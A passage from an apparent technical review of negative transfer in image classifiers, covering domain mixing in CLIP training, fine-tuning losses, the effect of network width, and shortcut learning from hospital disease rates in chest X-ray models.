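They explain the pattern with a linear classifier. Each step of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes the weights by a weighted sum of the training inputs. The weights can therefore never change in a direction in which the training inputs do not vary. If W is the space that the inputs span, training ends at

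final weights = w* + (the part of the initial weights perpendicular to W),

where w* depends only on the fine-tuning data. Pretraining sets the initial weights, so it can affect predictions only for test inputs that reach outside W. For an image that could have come from the fine-tuning data, earlier training on other domains neither helps nor hurts. Real networks are not linear and seldom train until nothing from pretraining remains within W, so this is only a rough guide. It also applies only to pretraining followed by fine-tuning, and not to pooling.

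Splitting the test data can also reveal harm that an average hides. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) describes a method that searches a shifted test set for images on which networks with higher accuracy on their own training domain do worse, the reverse of the usual trend. Such images sometimes made up more than half of a standard test set. The size of these subsets is more informative than their existence, because a search for a reversal will nearly always find a few examples.

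### Similarity and network size

A natural next experiment is to train small and large networks on the same subsets, ordered by similarity to the test domain. No published image study appears to have done this, but three recent studies each cover part of the design.

*How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (2026) varied how related the extra images were. The researchers trained networks on a dataset of cars, birds, clothes or products sold online, and added either the ImageNet classes related to that domain or a sample from all of ImageNet. The two additions gave similar gains, so the unrelated classes did no visible harm. The study measured retrieval rather than target error, using the share of test images whose nearest neighbour in the network's embedding belonged to the same class. It also did not rank images by distance.

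*Useful to Whom?* (2026) trained networks of several widths on the same subsets of ImageNet, but chose the subsets for either easy images or broad coverage of the data. Easy images work better when the subset is small, and the study measured the subset size at which broad coverage becomes better. On the full ImageNet, quadrupling the width moved this point by less than one image per class under one measure of easiness and by about seven under another. On a version with 100 classes, doubling the width moved it by 28 images per class. The best subset for a small network may therefore not be the best for a larger one, at least on small tasks.

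The third study, *Small-to-Large Generalization: Data Influences Models Consistently Across Scale* (2025), trained language models with 40 million to 760 million weights on ten different training sets. Four of these came from selection methods, most of which picked text to suit particular target tasks. Changes to the training data affected small and large models in similar ways, even though the smallest used up to 370 times less computation. If the same held for images, a small network could show which sketches to leave out of a large one's training set.

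## Does mixing domains hurt at web scale?

In CLIP training sets of tens of millions of images, mixing domains did little harm. Replacing more than a quarter of the photographs with drawings and paintings lowered accuracy on photographs by about one point, and adding them without removing any photographs raised it slightly. Accuracy fell more in two other situations, when the sketches in the training set showed only some of the objects in the test and when fine-tuning on one domain overwrote what a network had learned from the web.

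Much of this evidence comes from experiments that replace some photographs with sketches. In these experiments, it is easy to confuse negative transfer, where the sketches themselves harm accuracy, with dilution, where accuracy falls because the model trains on fewer photographs.

### Sorting LAION by style

Mayilvahanan and colleagues pruned LAION by similarity, which left most drawings in the pool. Some of the same researchers then sorted the images by style for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. One of them labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, based mainly on texture. Photographs and realistic computer graphics with fine texture counted as natural, and sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture as renditions. Collages, pictures made up mostly of text and borderline cases counted as ambiguous.

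The researchers used 13,000 of these labels to train several classifiers on top of a pretrained CLIP network, and kept the best one for each style. They then raised each classifier's confidence cut-off until 98% of the validation images it accepted were in the right style. At that cut-off, the natural-image classifier accepted only 41% of the natural validation images, and the rendition classifier accepted only 35% of the renditions.

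This gave 57 million natural images (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions (LAION-Rendition) from 200 million de-duplicated LAION images, leaving 64% unused. Ordinary cut-offs would have classed about 61% of the pool as natural and 14% as renditions, so the two sets contain only the clearest examples of each style. They may still contain mistakes. If 2% of LAION-Natural is misclassified, that is about a million images, some of them probably drawings.

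The researchers also ran the classifiers on the pool left after Mayilvahanan and colleagues deleted the closest matches to all six test sets. It still contained at least 11 million renditions, which probably explains much of CLIP's continued success on sketches.

### Replacing photographs with renditions

The researchers trained CLIP ViT-B/32 networks on LAION-Natural and on random LAION samples of the same size. On most cleaned rendition test sets, the networks trained on LAION-Natural reached about 0.4 times the accuracy of those trained on the random samples. This ratio hardly changed as both training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images.

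They then kept the total at 57 million and replaced some of the natural images with renditions. The table shows average accuracy on five photograph test sets and seven rendition test sets. The cleaned versions contain only test images that the style classifiers accepted.

| Training set (57 million images) | Photographs, cleaned | Renditions, cleaned | Photographs, original | Renditions, original |
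|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72% | 17.81% | 36.88% | 21.98% |
| 13 million renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% | 37.28% | 40.48% |
| 16 million renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% | 36.92% | 41.46% |
| Random LAION sample | 36.99% | 39.58% | 37.62% | 40.66% |

Replacing 16 million photographs, 28% of the training set, lowered accuracy on cleaned photographs by 1.1 points and raised accuracy on cleaned renditions by 24 points. Accuracy on the original photograph test sets did not fall.

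The two versions give different results partly because each favours a different network. The original photograph sets contain some renditions, which helps networks that trained on renditions. In a hand-labelled sample of 1,000 images from DomainNet's "real" domain, 111 were renditions. The cleaned sets contain only images that the same classifier would have put in LAION-Natural, which helps the network trained on natural images alone. The swap probably lowers accuracy by between zero and about one point. The project trained only about 28 CLIP networks, so most mixtures probably had a single run, and chance could account for part of a one-point difference.

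The random sample contained only an estimated 4.5 to 8 million renditions, but it did almost as well on renditions as the mixture with 13 million. The first few million renditions therefore seem to provide most of the benefit, though drawn elements in the ambiguous images may also have helped.

### The best ratio, and adding renditions

To find the best mixture, the researchers varied the ratio of renditions to natural images at several fixed dataset sizes. They plotted accuracy on photographs against accuracy on renditions and looked for the point farthest from the origin. According to the main text, the best ratio is between 1:3 and 1:1, but the plot's caption gives a range of 1:1 to 3:1. Both ranges include 1:1, so that is the safest reading. The best range was about the same at every size tested, but the largest possible equal mixture was 32 million images because there were only 16 million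 renditions.

This measure weights both domains equally. Someone who needs to classify only photographs and can train on a fixed number of images should probably use only photographs, since every rendition replaces a more useful image.

In a better test of harm, the researchers kept the number of natural images fixed and added more and more renditions. Accuracy on natural images rose slightly, with quickly diminishing returns, so they found dilution but no harm. Accuracy on renditions rose much faster, and networks that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. Training on natural images therefore helped the networks classify renditions, but much less per image than training on renditions did.

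De Silva and colleagues found that error rose when they added sketches, but they trained their networks on thirty photographs, while the CLIP networks had millions. The CLIP test also had only 16 million renditions, too few to outnumber a large set of photographs twenty to one. The researchers did not match the objects shown in the renditions and photographs, so some effects attributed to style may come from differences in subject.

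### Combining web sources

An earlier result seems less favourable to mixing. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP networks on captioned images from six sources: Flickr (the YFCC dataset), LAION, Reddit, Wikipedia, Shutterstock (stock photos), and a collection from other web pages. The best source depended on the test set. For example, Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch and Reddit did best on ObjectNet.

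They compared the sources by effective robustness. A network has more effective robustness than another if it does better on sketches at the same accuracy on ImageNet photographs. Networks trained on one source fall close to a line when their accuracy on sketches is plotted against their accuracy on photographs, with the inverse of Φ, the bell-curve function from the threshold example, applied to both. Training on more images from the same source moves a network along the line, and changing the source moves the line.

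When Nguyen and colleagues combined 7.5 million images from YFCC with 7.5 million from LAION, the robustness line fell between those for 15 million images from either source alone. Using all 30 million images gave almost the same line as the 15-million mixture. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's line to the other's. They concluded that mixing dilutes the robustness of the best source, and recommended taking more images from the better sources instead of sampling evenly from all.

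This conclusion is about the line, and accuracy on sketches can still rise when the line gets worse. Their own model of a linear classifier shows why. Each source has a direction that separates its two classes, plus noise. If the noise is equally strong in every source, the accuracy after training on n images from source s is

accuracy on test set t = Φ(pₛₜ · cₜ · √n),

where pₛₜ measures how much the source's direction helps to separate the classes in the test set, and cₜ covers everything that does not depend on the source. The √n is the same for every test set, so it cancels when two accuracies are compared, and the line does not depend on the amount of data. Pooling two sources averages their directions, so the line for the mixture falls between the lines for the two sources.

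Suppose Shutterstock has p = 1 on sketches and a second source of equal size has p = 0.5. Pooling them lowers p to 0.75 but doubles n. Since 0.75 × √2 is about 1.06, accuracy on sketches rises slightly, even though effective robustness may fall. In this model, a second source of equal size causes negative transfer, meaning lower accuracy on sketches, only if its p is less than about 41% of the first source's. Above that level, the mixture is less robust but more accurate.

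Each of Nguyen and colleagues' sources contains several domains, but *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* mixed two single-domain sets, and effective robustness again fell between the two. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), which describes networks that learn from text, images and video together, combined captioned images from MetaCLIP with images from Shutterstock. The MetaCLIP images trained the network to describe pictures and the Shutterstock images trained it to generate them, and the combination kept the strengths of both sources. That may be because each source trained a different skill, and the result does not concern classification accuracy.

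### Sketches of some objects but not others

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) used smaller training sets but controlled them more closely. They started from ImageNet-Captions, which has roughly half a million captioned images, mostly photographs, and added DomainNet photographs. They then added images in DomainNet's five other styles and reduced the mixtures to comparable sizes. The test images showed 15 kinds of object in one style, and the network had to choose among all 345 DomainNet classes. The table gives accuracies averaged over three runs.

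| Test style | Photographs only | Photographs and the four other styles | Photographs and the test style | Photographs and all five styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 20.3% | 27.4% | 37.2% | 36.6% |
| Infographics | 11.8% | 13.6% | 21.5% | 18.8% |
| Paintings | 34.1% | 33.8% | 45.5% | 41.8% |
| Quick drawings | 0.8% | 4.8% | 56.0% | 51.5% |
| Sketches | 19.5% | 30.1% | 50.3% | 44.3% |

When the training set contained no sketches, adding the other four styles raised accuracy on sketches by more than 10 points. Most of the gain came from clip art and paintings, while infographics and quick drawings had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy. When the training set already contained sketches, adding the same four styles lowered accuracy on sketches by 6 points. The last two columns come from training sets of the same size, so this loss includes the effect of dilution, and we can't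 tell from the table whether the added styles also did harm.

Another of their experiments gives clearer evidence of harm. They added sketches of the 330 classes outside the test, but none of the 15 test classes, and compared the result with training on photographs alone. With ImageNet-Captions as the base, accuracy on sketches of the test classes hardly changed, but the same experiment with clip art lowered accuracy from 20.3% to 17.1%. With a much larger base, the web dataset CC12M, adding the sketches lowered accuracy on sketches from 48.3% to 41.7%. Dilution cannot explain this loss, because DomainNet has only about 70,000 sketches and the training set had about 10 million images. The size of the effect is uncertain, because they report no spread between runs for CC12M and the drop was only one point with a base of intermediate size.

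Kempf and colleagues suggest that the network learned to assume that a sketch always shows one of the 330 classes. It would then tend to mislabel a sketched lion as some other object. To test this, they returned to the smaller base and replaced the sketches with ImageNet-Sketch images of objects that were not among the 345 possible answers. Accuracy rose from 19.2% to 27.1%. Some of that gain may come from the wider variety of sketches, but much of it plausibly comes from removing the shortcut. In the running example, adding sketches of dogs but none of horses could make a classifier worse at recognising sketched horses.

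Mixing domains has also hurt performance outside image classification, in networks that read text as pictures. In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026), adding languages lowered scores on the original ones even though the data and computation for each language stayed the same. A larger network recovered the lost performance.

### Pretraining on the web, then fine-tuning

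Training on domains in sequence, with web images first and a specialised dataset afterwards, can lower accuracy far more than training on them together. *DALIP* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of BioCLIP, a CLIP network fine-tuned on biological images. Fine-tuning improved its performance on biological tasks but reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 67.0% to 18.6%, which is negative transfer if ImageNet is the target domain.

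Wu and colleagues tried to avoid this loss by mixing general web images into the specialised data. Their training set has 10 million plant images and 3 million general ones, so general images make up 23%. They chose the ratio by measuring accuracy on plants and on ImageNet at several ratios and fitting the curve

accuracy = α + β · exp(γ · r)

for each domain, where r is that domain's share of the data and the other three numbers come from the fit. They report that the mixture improved accuracy on plants while preserving the network's general ability. *R&B* (2025) takes a more automatic approach, regrouping the training data into new domains and balancing their shares, and reports that the method also works for CLIP networks trained on 3.8 million filtered web pairs.

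Fine-tuning can also remove the advantage of a larger pretraining set. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, started with pretrained networks that had all been fine-tuned on ImageNet. They fine-tuned each network further on one of eight ImageNet variants, which include sketches, cartoons and blurred or noisy photographs, and measured the average change in its accuracy on the other seven. They repeated this for every variant.

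Before fine-tuning on the variants, the network pretrained on LAION-2B, a set of about two billion images, was generally the best. It classified 55.4% of ImageNet-Sketch correctly, compared with 28.0% for a network trained only on ImageNet. After fine-tuning on the variants, however, the network with the largest and most diverse pretraining set was the least robust. Hwang and colleagues report that this can happen when the fine-tuning set is small. The best method for the LAION-2B network was to train only its last layer, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged.

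The extra web images were not necessarily harmful in themselves, since the network trained on them was the better one until the second round of fine-tuning. Besides the amount of data, the networks differed in their first training, which used captions for LAION-2B and class labels for ImageNet. The standard recipe used the same learning rate for both, which may have suited one better. The benchmark's score also measures change from the starting point, and a network that starts with higher accuracy can lose more.

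Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues tested the content of the pretraining set more directly in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023). They pretrained networks on either the animal classes or the object classes of ImageNet, about 600,000 images each. They then fine-tuned the networks on wildlife photographs from automatic cameras and tested them on photographs from cameras in other places. The networks pretrained on animals scored slightly higher, but both groups had roughly the same effective robustness, and both were much more robust than networks without pretraining.

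The number of pretraining images mattered more than their subject. Pretraining on 25,000 images, a fifth the size of the fine-tuning set, made the networks noticeably more robust, while pretraining on 5,000 made almost no difference. With the total fixed at 60,000 images, sets with more classes and sets with more images per class worked equally well.

The experiment replaced animals with objects while keeping the total number of images the same, so it does not show whether adding objects to a full set of animals would help or hurt. The animal and object images were also all ordinary ImageNet pictures, so they differed far more in content than in style. When Ramanujan and colleagues pretrained on computer-generated fractals instead, the networks were much less robust than those pretrained on natural-looking images, even with ten times as many fractals.

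## Do larger networks suffer less?

The evidence only partly supports the idea that an extra domain harms a larger network less because it has more room to learn both sketches and photographs. In the most careful study of network width, training on two datasets together lowered accuracy for the smallest network and mostly raised it for the largest. But in the experiments with 100 target images, a larger network's error fell and then rose just as a small one's did, and it was usually a little higher.

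### The capacity argument

In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a practical guide for engineers, Andrew Ng (2022) argues for larger networks using the example of an app that detects cats in its users' photographs. The developer has 10,000 photographs from users (the target domain) and 20,000 from the internet. The internet photographs give the network more examples of cats, and some of what it learns from them carries over to the app. But the network also uses part of its capacity to learn properties that only internet photographs have, such as higher resolution or different framing, which leaves less capacity for the users' photographs.

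Ng compares a neural network to the brain as Sherlock Holmes described it, an attic where useless facts push out useful ones. He argues that if the developer has the computing power to train a big enough network, the network has room for both kinds of photograph and adding the internet images is safe. He thinks the risk was real for older systems, which put a simple linear classifier on top of hand-designed features, but has "greatly diminished" with large neural networks. This is engineering reasoning, which Ng does not support with an experiment.

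The argument holds only if some function gives the right label for an input from either source without knowing the source. Cat photographs meet this condition, but house prices predicted from size do not, because a house of a given size costs far more in New York than in Detroit. Adding Detroit prices to the training data makes predictions for New York worse, and a larger model would not help, because size alone does not determine the price.

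Sketches of horses meet Ng's condition, because one function can label both sketches and photographs correctly. The two cameras in the threshold example do not, because the same brightness reading can mean night on one and day on the other. The ships and trucks that De Silva and colleagues added to birds and cats also meet it, though less obviously. The label "bird" is wrong for a ship, but no picture of a ship is also a picture of a bird, so a large enough network could learn all four classes without conflict.

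Limited network capacity is an unlikely explanation for the dip in those experiments, because SmallConv has about 120,000 weights and trained on at most 2,100 images in the ship-and-truck runs. Target images were the scarce resource. A hundred photographs leave many possible rules for telling birds from cats, and a larger network does not narrow them down. Ng's argument fits better where data are plentiful, as in *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, where a larger network recovered the scores lost by adding languages.

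### Why a larger network could suffer more

Flexibility can also lower a network's accuracy. A small network may learn only coarse outlines, which sketches and photographs share, while a large one may also learn pencil strokes and blank backgrounds. If those details affect its predictions on photographs, the large network does worse.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, worked out a version of this for regression. They mix real data with "synthetic" data, meaning any data from a different distribution. The two kinds have the same inputs, but their labels come from different rules. When there are many more examples than features, the error on real data has the same two parts as in the formula from Jain and colleagues. One comes from noise and shrinks as data is added. The other is the squared out-of-domain share times c², where c² is the average squared difference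 between the labels that the two rules give the same input. This part does not shrink if the share stays fixed. Dohmatob and colleagues stress that a share as small as 1% can create such an error floor, but the floor is then one ten-thousandth of c², so it matters only when the rules differ greatly or the error is already tiny.

To study the effect of model size, they passed the inputs through a fixed random layer and trained only the weights on its outputs. This is a crude model of a neural network whose width they could vary. With 500 training examples in total, the largest models did best when the synthetic data were close to the real data, and a medium-sized model did best when the synthetic data were poorer. Very small models never did best. The theory predicts that distant data harm larger models more until the number of trained weights equals the number of examples, and that the trend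 can reverse beyond that point.

Their image experiment used two-layer networks on MNIST digits. Another network, the teacher, supplied the training labels, with random noise added, and the test used the correct labels. With 10,000 to 50,000 training images, wider networks did worse. Because every training label was synthetic, the experiment shows that a wide network copies a flawed teacher more closely, but not what happens when someone adds a second domain to correctly labelled images.

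Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, reach a similar conclusion for a model trained step by step, as networks are. Mixing the two sources biases the model towards the wrong rule, but only along the directions it has learned so far. Larger models may suffer more, probably because they learn more of those directions. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) shows that when a single regression model is trained on two groups, having more parameters than the data require can widen the difference in error between them, even when the groups are the same size.

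Dohmatob and colleagues and Li and Zou assume that the same input gets different labels in the two domains, as in the Detroit example. Ng's claim excludes that case, so their theories do not contradict it. Together, the theories and Ng's claim suggest that a larger network should help when one rule fits both domains and may hurt when the rules conflict. Adding sketches of the right animals is much closer to the first case.

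Size does not always matter much, even where the theory ought to apply. In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), language models with 410 million to 12 billion weights stayed within 3% of baseline performance at every size when up to 20% of the training data was synthetic text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that one round of training on synthetic text need not lower performance and can improve it, although textbook-style text did produce the predicted decline.

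### One network at four widths

Zhang, Hayes and Kanan (2021) ran the most direct test of the capacity argument in *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning*. They varied only the number of filters per layer in ResNet-32, a 32-layer convolutional network, to make four networks with 29,000 to 1.85 million weights. Their three datasets were CIFAR-100 (objects and scenes), MiniPlaces (scenes) and Tiny-ImageNet (objects and scenes), each with 100 classes and 500 training images per class, all 32 by 32 pixels. They trained every network from scratch three times on each dataset alone and three times on each pair.

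The table gives the accuracy of the networks that trained on a single dataset, which is the baseline for measuring harm.

| Weights | CIFAR-100 | MiniPlaces | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29,000 | 42.4% | 23.2% | 32.5% |
| 116,000 | 57.1% | 29.8% | 43.3% |
| 463,000 | 65.3% | 32.0% | 49.8% |
| 1,848,000 | 70.5% | 32.8% | 53.3% |

A change in accuracy can hide two opposite effects, so Zhang, Hayes and Kanan measured them separately. Interference is the share of the test images that the single-dataset network got right and the jointly trained network gets wrong. Transfer is the share of the images that the single-dataset network got wrong and the joint one gets right. Suppose the first network gets 50 of 100 images right, and the joint network gets 40 of those right plus 12 of the others. Interference is 10/50, or 20%, transfer is 12/50, or 24%, and accuracy rises by two points. In general,

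change in accuracy = transfer · (1 − a) − interference · a,

where a is the accuracy of the single-dataset network.

The results mostly favour the capacity argument. As the networks grew, interference generally fell and transfer rose, by smaller amounts at each step. The smallest networks showed some transfer but still lost accuracy from joint training, while nearly all the largest gained accuracy despite some interference. Networks trained on all three datasets followed the same trend but levelled off later, as expected if more domains need more capacity.

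There were exceptions. When Tiny-ImageNet was paired with MiniPlaces, the gain on Tiny-ImageNet shrank slightly as the network grew beyond 116,000 weights, although interference kept falling and transfer kept rising. This can happen under the formula because a wider network has more correct answers to lose and fewer mistakes to fix, so interference has to fall to keep the gain constant. Between 116,000 and 1.85 million weights, the baseline on Tiny-ImageNet rose from 43.3% to 53.3%. If transfer and interference had both been 20% at each size, a gain of 2.7 points would have become a loss of 1.3.

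The other exception matters more for pooled training. Zhang, Hayes and Kanan tried three ways of weighting the two datasets in the loss. Two adjusted the weights during training, and the third counted both datasets equally. Equal weighting is the closest of the three to simple pooling, and so to the rest of these experiments. With equal weights, joint training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 at every width. When the second dataset was MiniPlaces, the drop in accuracy even grew between the two widest networks, because transfer stopped rising. The adjustable weights turned the drop on CIFAR-100 into a gain for the two widest networks.

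With equal weights, choosing the more similar extra dataset improved transfer by a larger margin as the networks widened.

The study also differs from pooling in that each dataset has its own output layer, and the network is told at test time which dataset each image comes from. The domains therefore compete for capacity in the shared layers but not for the same outputs, so the study leaves out one way in which pooled sketches could lower accuracy. The interference and transfer scores also contain some noise, because two networks that start from different random weights make different mistakes even after training on identical images. Both scores would therefore be above zero even if the second dataset had no effect. If the predictions of wider networks vary less from run to run, that would explain part of the fall in interference.

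Zhang, Hayes and Kanan left out networks more than twice the standard width because they overfitted in early trials. Their curves therefore stop at about the width where too much capacity might begin to matter. They cite a 2019 study by Wu, Zhang and Ré, who found that a network learning several tasks can do worse if it is too large. One possible reason is that a very large network can learn each task with separate weights, so the tasks don't help each other.

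### A small and a larger network on the same images

De Silva and colleagues tested both SmallConv and WRN-10-2 on their 20 combinations of CIFAR-10 tasks. Judging by its layer sizes, WRN-10-2 has about 300,000 weights, two and a half times as many as SmallConv. Both networks showed the dip in the first three rows of the table. The approximate ranges again come from the plots' axes and include results from weighted training.

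| Target task | Added images | SmallConv error | WRN-10-2 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane or automobile | Ships and trucks | 14–20% | 18–25% |
| Bird or cat | Deer and dogs | 30–35% | 31–43% |
| Bird or cat | Ships and trucks | 31–38% | 31–43% |
| Frog or horse | Ships and trucks | 13–28% | 20–40% |
| Frog or horse | Birds and cats | 11–44% | 18–43% |
| Ship or truck | Birds and cats | 18–34% | 16–32% |

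The larger network, WRN-10-2, had a higher maximum error than the smaller one in 15 of the 20 combinations, a lower maximum in three and the same in two. On average, its maximum error was about four points higher and its minimum about two points higher. It was therefore somewhat worse overall, and its error varied a little more as the number of added images changed.

This is weak evidence against the idea that size protects a network. The difference in size is small, and the two networks also differ in design, since WRN-10-2 has shortcut connections that let signals skip layers and SmallConv has none. WRN-10-2 may just be worse at learning from 100 images. A third network extends the range a little. The dip also appears in De Silva and colleagues' plot of bird-or-cat errors at several target-set sizes, which is labeled "WRN-10-4". That network has about 1.2 million weights, ten times as many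 as SmallConv.

Zhang and colleagues also compared SmallConv with WRN-10-2, training on two of the CIFAR-10 tasks and testing on a third. WRN-10-2 did better at first, but SmallConv overtook it as the training set grew. This matches the second argument, because a more flexible network trained on more images fits the training tasks more closely and may transfer less to other tasks. But the labels in the third task are arbitrary for these networks, so a lead on this test may mean very little.

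The other results in both studies can't separate the effect of network size from that of the benchmark. Both studies use SmallConv for rotated digits, WRN-10-2 for most CIFAR-10 tasks and for CINIC-10, and the much larger WRN-16-4 for PACS and DomainNet. Zhang and colleagues say they chose different networks for different tasks to see the error patterns better. For example, sketches caused a shallower dip on PACS than trucks did on CIFAR-10. The larger network might have reduced the harm, but sketches of horses are also far less misleading than trucks labelled "cat", and there were only 30 target images.

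### Do the same images hurt at every size?

If the images that hurt a small network also hurt a large one, experimenters could find them with little compute. *Small-to-Large Generalization* found that changes in training text affect small and large language models in similar ways. It also includes a test on images, using ResNets of very different widths, the largest with about 100 million weights for ImageNet and a billion for CIFAR-10.

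The method gives each training image a score for how much it raises or lowers the loss on a particular test image. The sum of the scores in a training subset predicts the loss after training on that subset. The researchers computed scores from networks of every size, then checked how well each set of scores predicted the largest network's losses over many random subsets. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for no relation.

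On ImageNet, scores from the largest network reached a correlation of 0.21, and scores from networks up to 1,000 times smaller never fell below 0.19. On CIFAR-10, the scores became much worse only below that size. In the researchers' examples, the most helpful and most harmful training images for a given test image largely overlapped across network sizes.

This suggests that a small network could identify many of the images that would hurt a large one. But the correlation is only 0.21, so the scores leave out most of what determines the loss. The researchers attribute the low correlation to the scoring method and randomness in training. ImageNet also consists mainly of photographs, so the harmful images were mostly photographs rather than out-of-domain images.

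The scores also cannot describe sketches that help at first and hurt later. They treat each image's contribution as fixed and additive, so a thousand sketches must have about ten times the effect of a hundred similar ones. Two networks might agree on which sketches are least useful and still differ widely in how many can be added before error rises.

On two language tests, small models did no better than guessing, yet their losses closely tracked those of the large model as the training data changed. If the same held for images, networks as inaccurate as those in De Silva and colleagues' experiments could still give useful information about larger ones. But the smallest language models were poor guides to the large model on two other tests, so a model can be too small to serve as a proxy.

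### The missing experiment

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained modern residual networks or vision transformers of several sizes on the same small target set while adding more and more out-of-domain images. The experiments with this design use networks with about a million weights or fewer. Studies of larger networks either vary something else or do not vary size.

The closest recent test used pretrained networks. *Residual Feature Integration is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer* (2025) tested adapters, small trainable modules that adjust a pretrained network to a new task. Larger adapters did not overcome the harm from a mismatch between the pretraining data and the target data. This is only weak evidence about pooled training, because adapters work with features the pretrained network has already learned, while a larger network in pooled training learns more features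 of its own.

A good test would keep one architecture, vary only its width, and add the same sketches to the same photographs at each width. It would also repeat this with more photographs, because a large network that starts from thirty images may fail for lack of data. It should report both target error and the negative transfer gap, since the two can rank networks differently. If adding sketches raises a wide network's error from 20% to 23% and leaves a narrow one's at 35%, the wide network has the larger gap but is still the better classifier.

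## Can extra data hurt for reasons other than distance?

Extra images can lower accuracy even when they make the training set more like the test set, so distance between domains is not the only cause. Differences in label rates are another. If a disease is common at one hospital and rare at another, a network that trains on X-rays from both can use the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis. A network can also use the domain as a clue to the class when the target-domain images cover only some of the classes. A larger training set can look harmful because the network has not trained on it for long enough. Average accuracy can also hide harm to part of the test set.

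### X-rays from a second hospital

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used four public collections of chest X-rays, treating each as a separate hospital. Disease rates differ greatly between the collections.

| | MIMIC | CheXpert | NIH | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 243,000 | 192,000 | 113,000 | 100,000 |
| Pneumonia | 6.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 17.1% | 12.4% | 2.5% | 9.2% |
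| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 11.8% | 26.0% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Any of seven diseases | 50.7% | 70.4% | 28.0% | 23.0% |

One study compared a convolutional network trained on a single hospital's images with another trained on the same images plus those of a second hospital. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and the test images came from both hospitals. The 12 ordered pairs of hospitals and nine yes-or-no labels gave 108 settings, each run three times.

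The measure was worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever group of test images the network classifies worst. The four groups are images of sick and healthy patients at each of the two hospitals.

Adding the second hospital's images lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 settings (43%), even though those images came from a domain in the test set and so moved the training mix closer to the test mix. Part of the benefit in the other settings came from having more images. When Compton and colleagues randomly cut the pooled set to the size of the single hospital's, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of settings.

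Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, found that adding hospitals could also lower accuracy in predicting deaths from intensive-care records. They attribute this mainly to distance, because a new source far enough from the test data makes the whole training set less like the test data. That explanation does not fit the X-ray results, where the second hospital supplied part of the test set.

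### How the hospital becomes a clue

Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 X-rays, with these invented numbers:

| Hospital | Sick | Healthy | Share sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| B | 100 | 900 | 10% |

1. A network that trains on hospital A alone gains nothing from recognising A's images, because all its images come from there.
2. In the pooled set, the rule "sick if from A, healthy if from B" gets 700 + 900 of the 2,000 images right. That is 80% without looking at anyone's lungs.
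3. Scanners and image processing leave traces in the pictures, so the network can tell the hospitals apart. Using the rule lowers the training loss.
4. The network combines the rule with what it sees in the lungs. Suppose a faint shadow is three times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones. At hospital A, the odds of disease go from 7:3 to 7:1, a probability of 88%. At hospital B they go from 1:9 to 1:3, a probability of 25%. The same shadow leads to "sick" at A and "healthy" at B.

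This rule fails for sick patients at B and healthy patients at A. Average accuracy may well rise, since the rule is right for four patients out of five. A network trained on B alone would also learn that disease is rare there, so the errors on B's sick patients need not be negative transfer in the formal sense, which counts all target images equally. Still, missing sick patients is a serious fault in a medical classifier, and the harm would grow if the disease rates changed after training.

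Compton and colleagues checked whether their networks behaved this way. They call the patients the rule gets right the shortcut group and the rest the leftover group. A network that had learned more about lungs should not get worse on either group. In 37 of the 47 harmful settings, accuracy rose on the shortcut group and fell on the leftover group.

A linear classifier could identify the hospital almost perfectly from the internal features of networks trained only to detect disease, even for hospitals absent from the networks' training sets. The same features gave only 70–80% accuracy on the disease. Another network, trained to recognise hospitals from only the central 8 by 8 pixels of each image, separated MIMIC and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images 99.6% of the time.

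Harm was more common when the disease was rarer at the added hospital. Adding NIH, which has low rates of most diseases, lowered worst-group accuracy in 59% of its settings, compared with 33% for MIMIC. The network may be using the hospital as a cue, or, more simply, the extra healthy images may make it answer "healthy" more often everywhere. The simpler explanation would lower accuracy for sick patients but raise it for healthy patients at the high-rate hospital. For most of the diseases, those healthy patients make up most of the leftover group. Accuracy in that group fell, which favours the hospital explanation.

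Different disease rates did not always lead to harm. The rates differ widely between hospitals for both pneumonia and cardiomegaly, but adding data from a second hospital often hurt performance on pneumonia and almost always helped on cardiomegaly. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so the network relies less on other clues. They also note that the datasets may have labelled diseases differently, a possibility their experiments do not rule out.

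*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* reports an extreme case, in which adding outside datasets made the network miss more abnormal scans. The outside datasets supplied only abnormal scans, and every normal scan came from the target domain, so any training scan that looked foreign was abnormal. That rule was useless on the test set, which contained only target scans. A classifier using the same pretrained features could identify the source of nearly every scan. But the outside scans also showed more obvious tumours, and one set was digitised film, so distance may account for some of the loss.

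### When balancing works

If unequal disease rates cause the problem, equalising them should help. Compton and colleagues did this by deleting healthy images from the hospital with the lower rate. In the invented example, hospital B would keep its 100 sick patients and only 43 of its 900 healthy ones, so the disease rate would be 70% at both hospitals.

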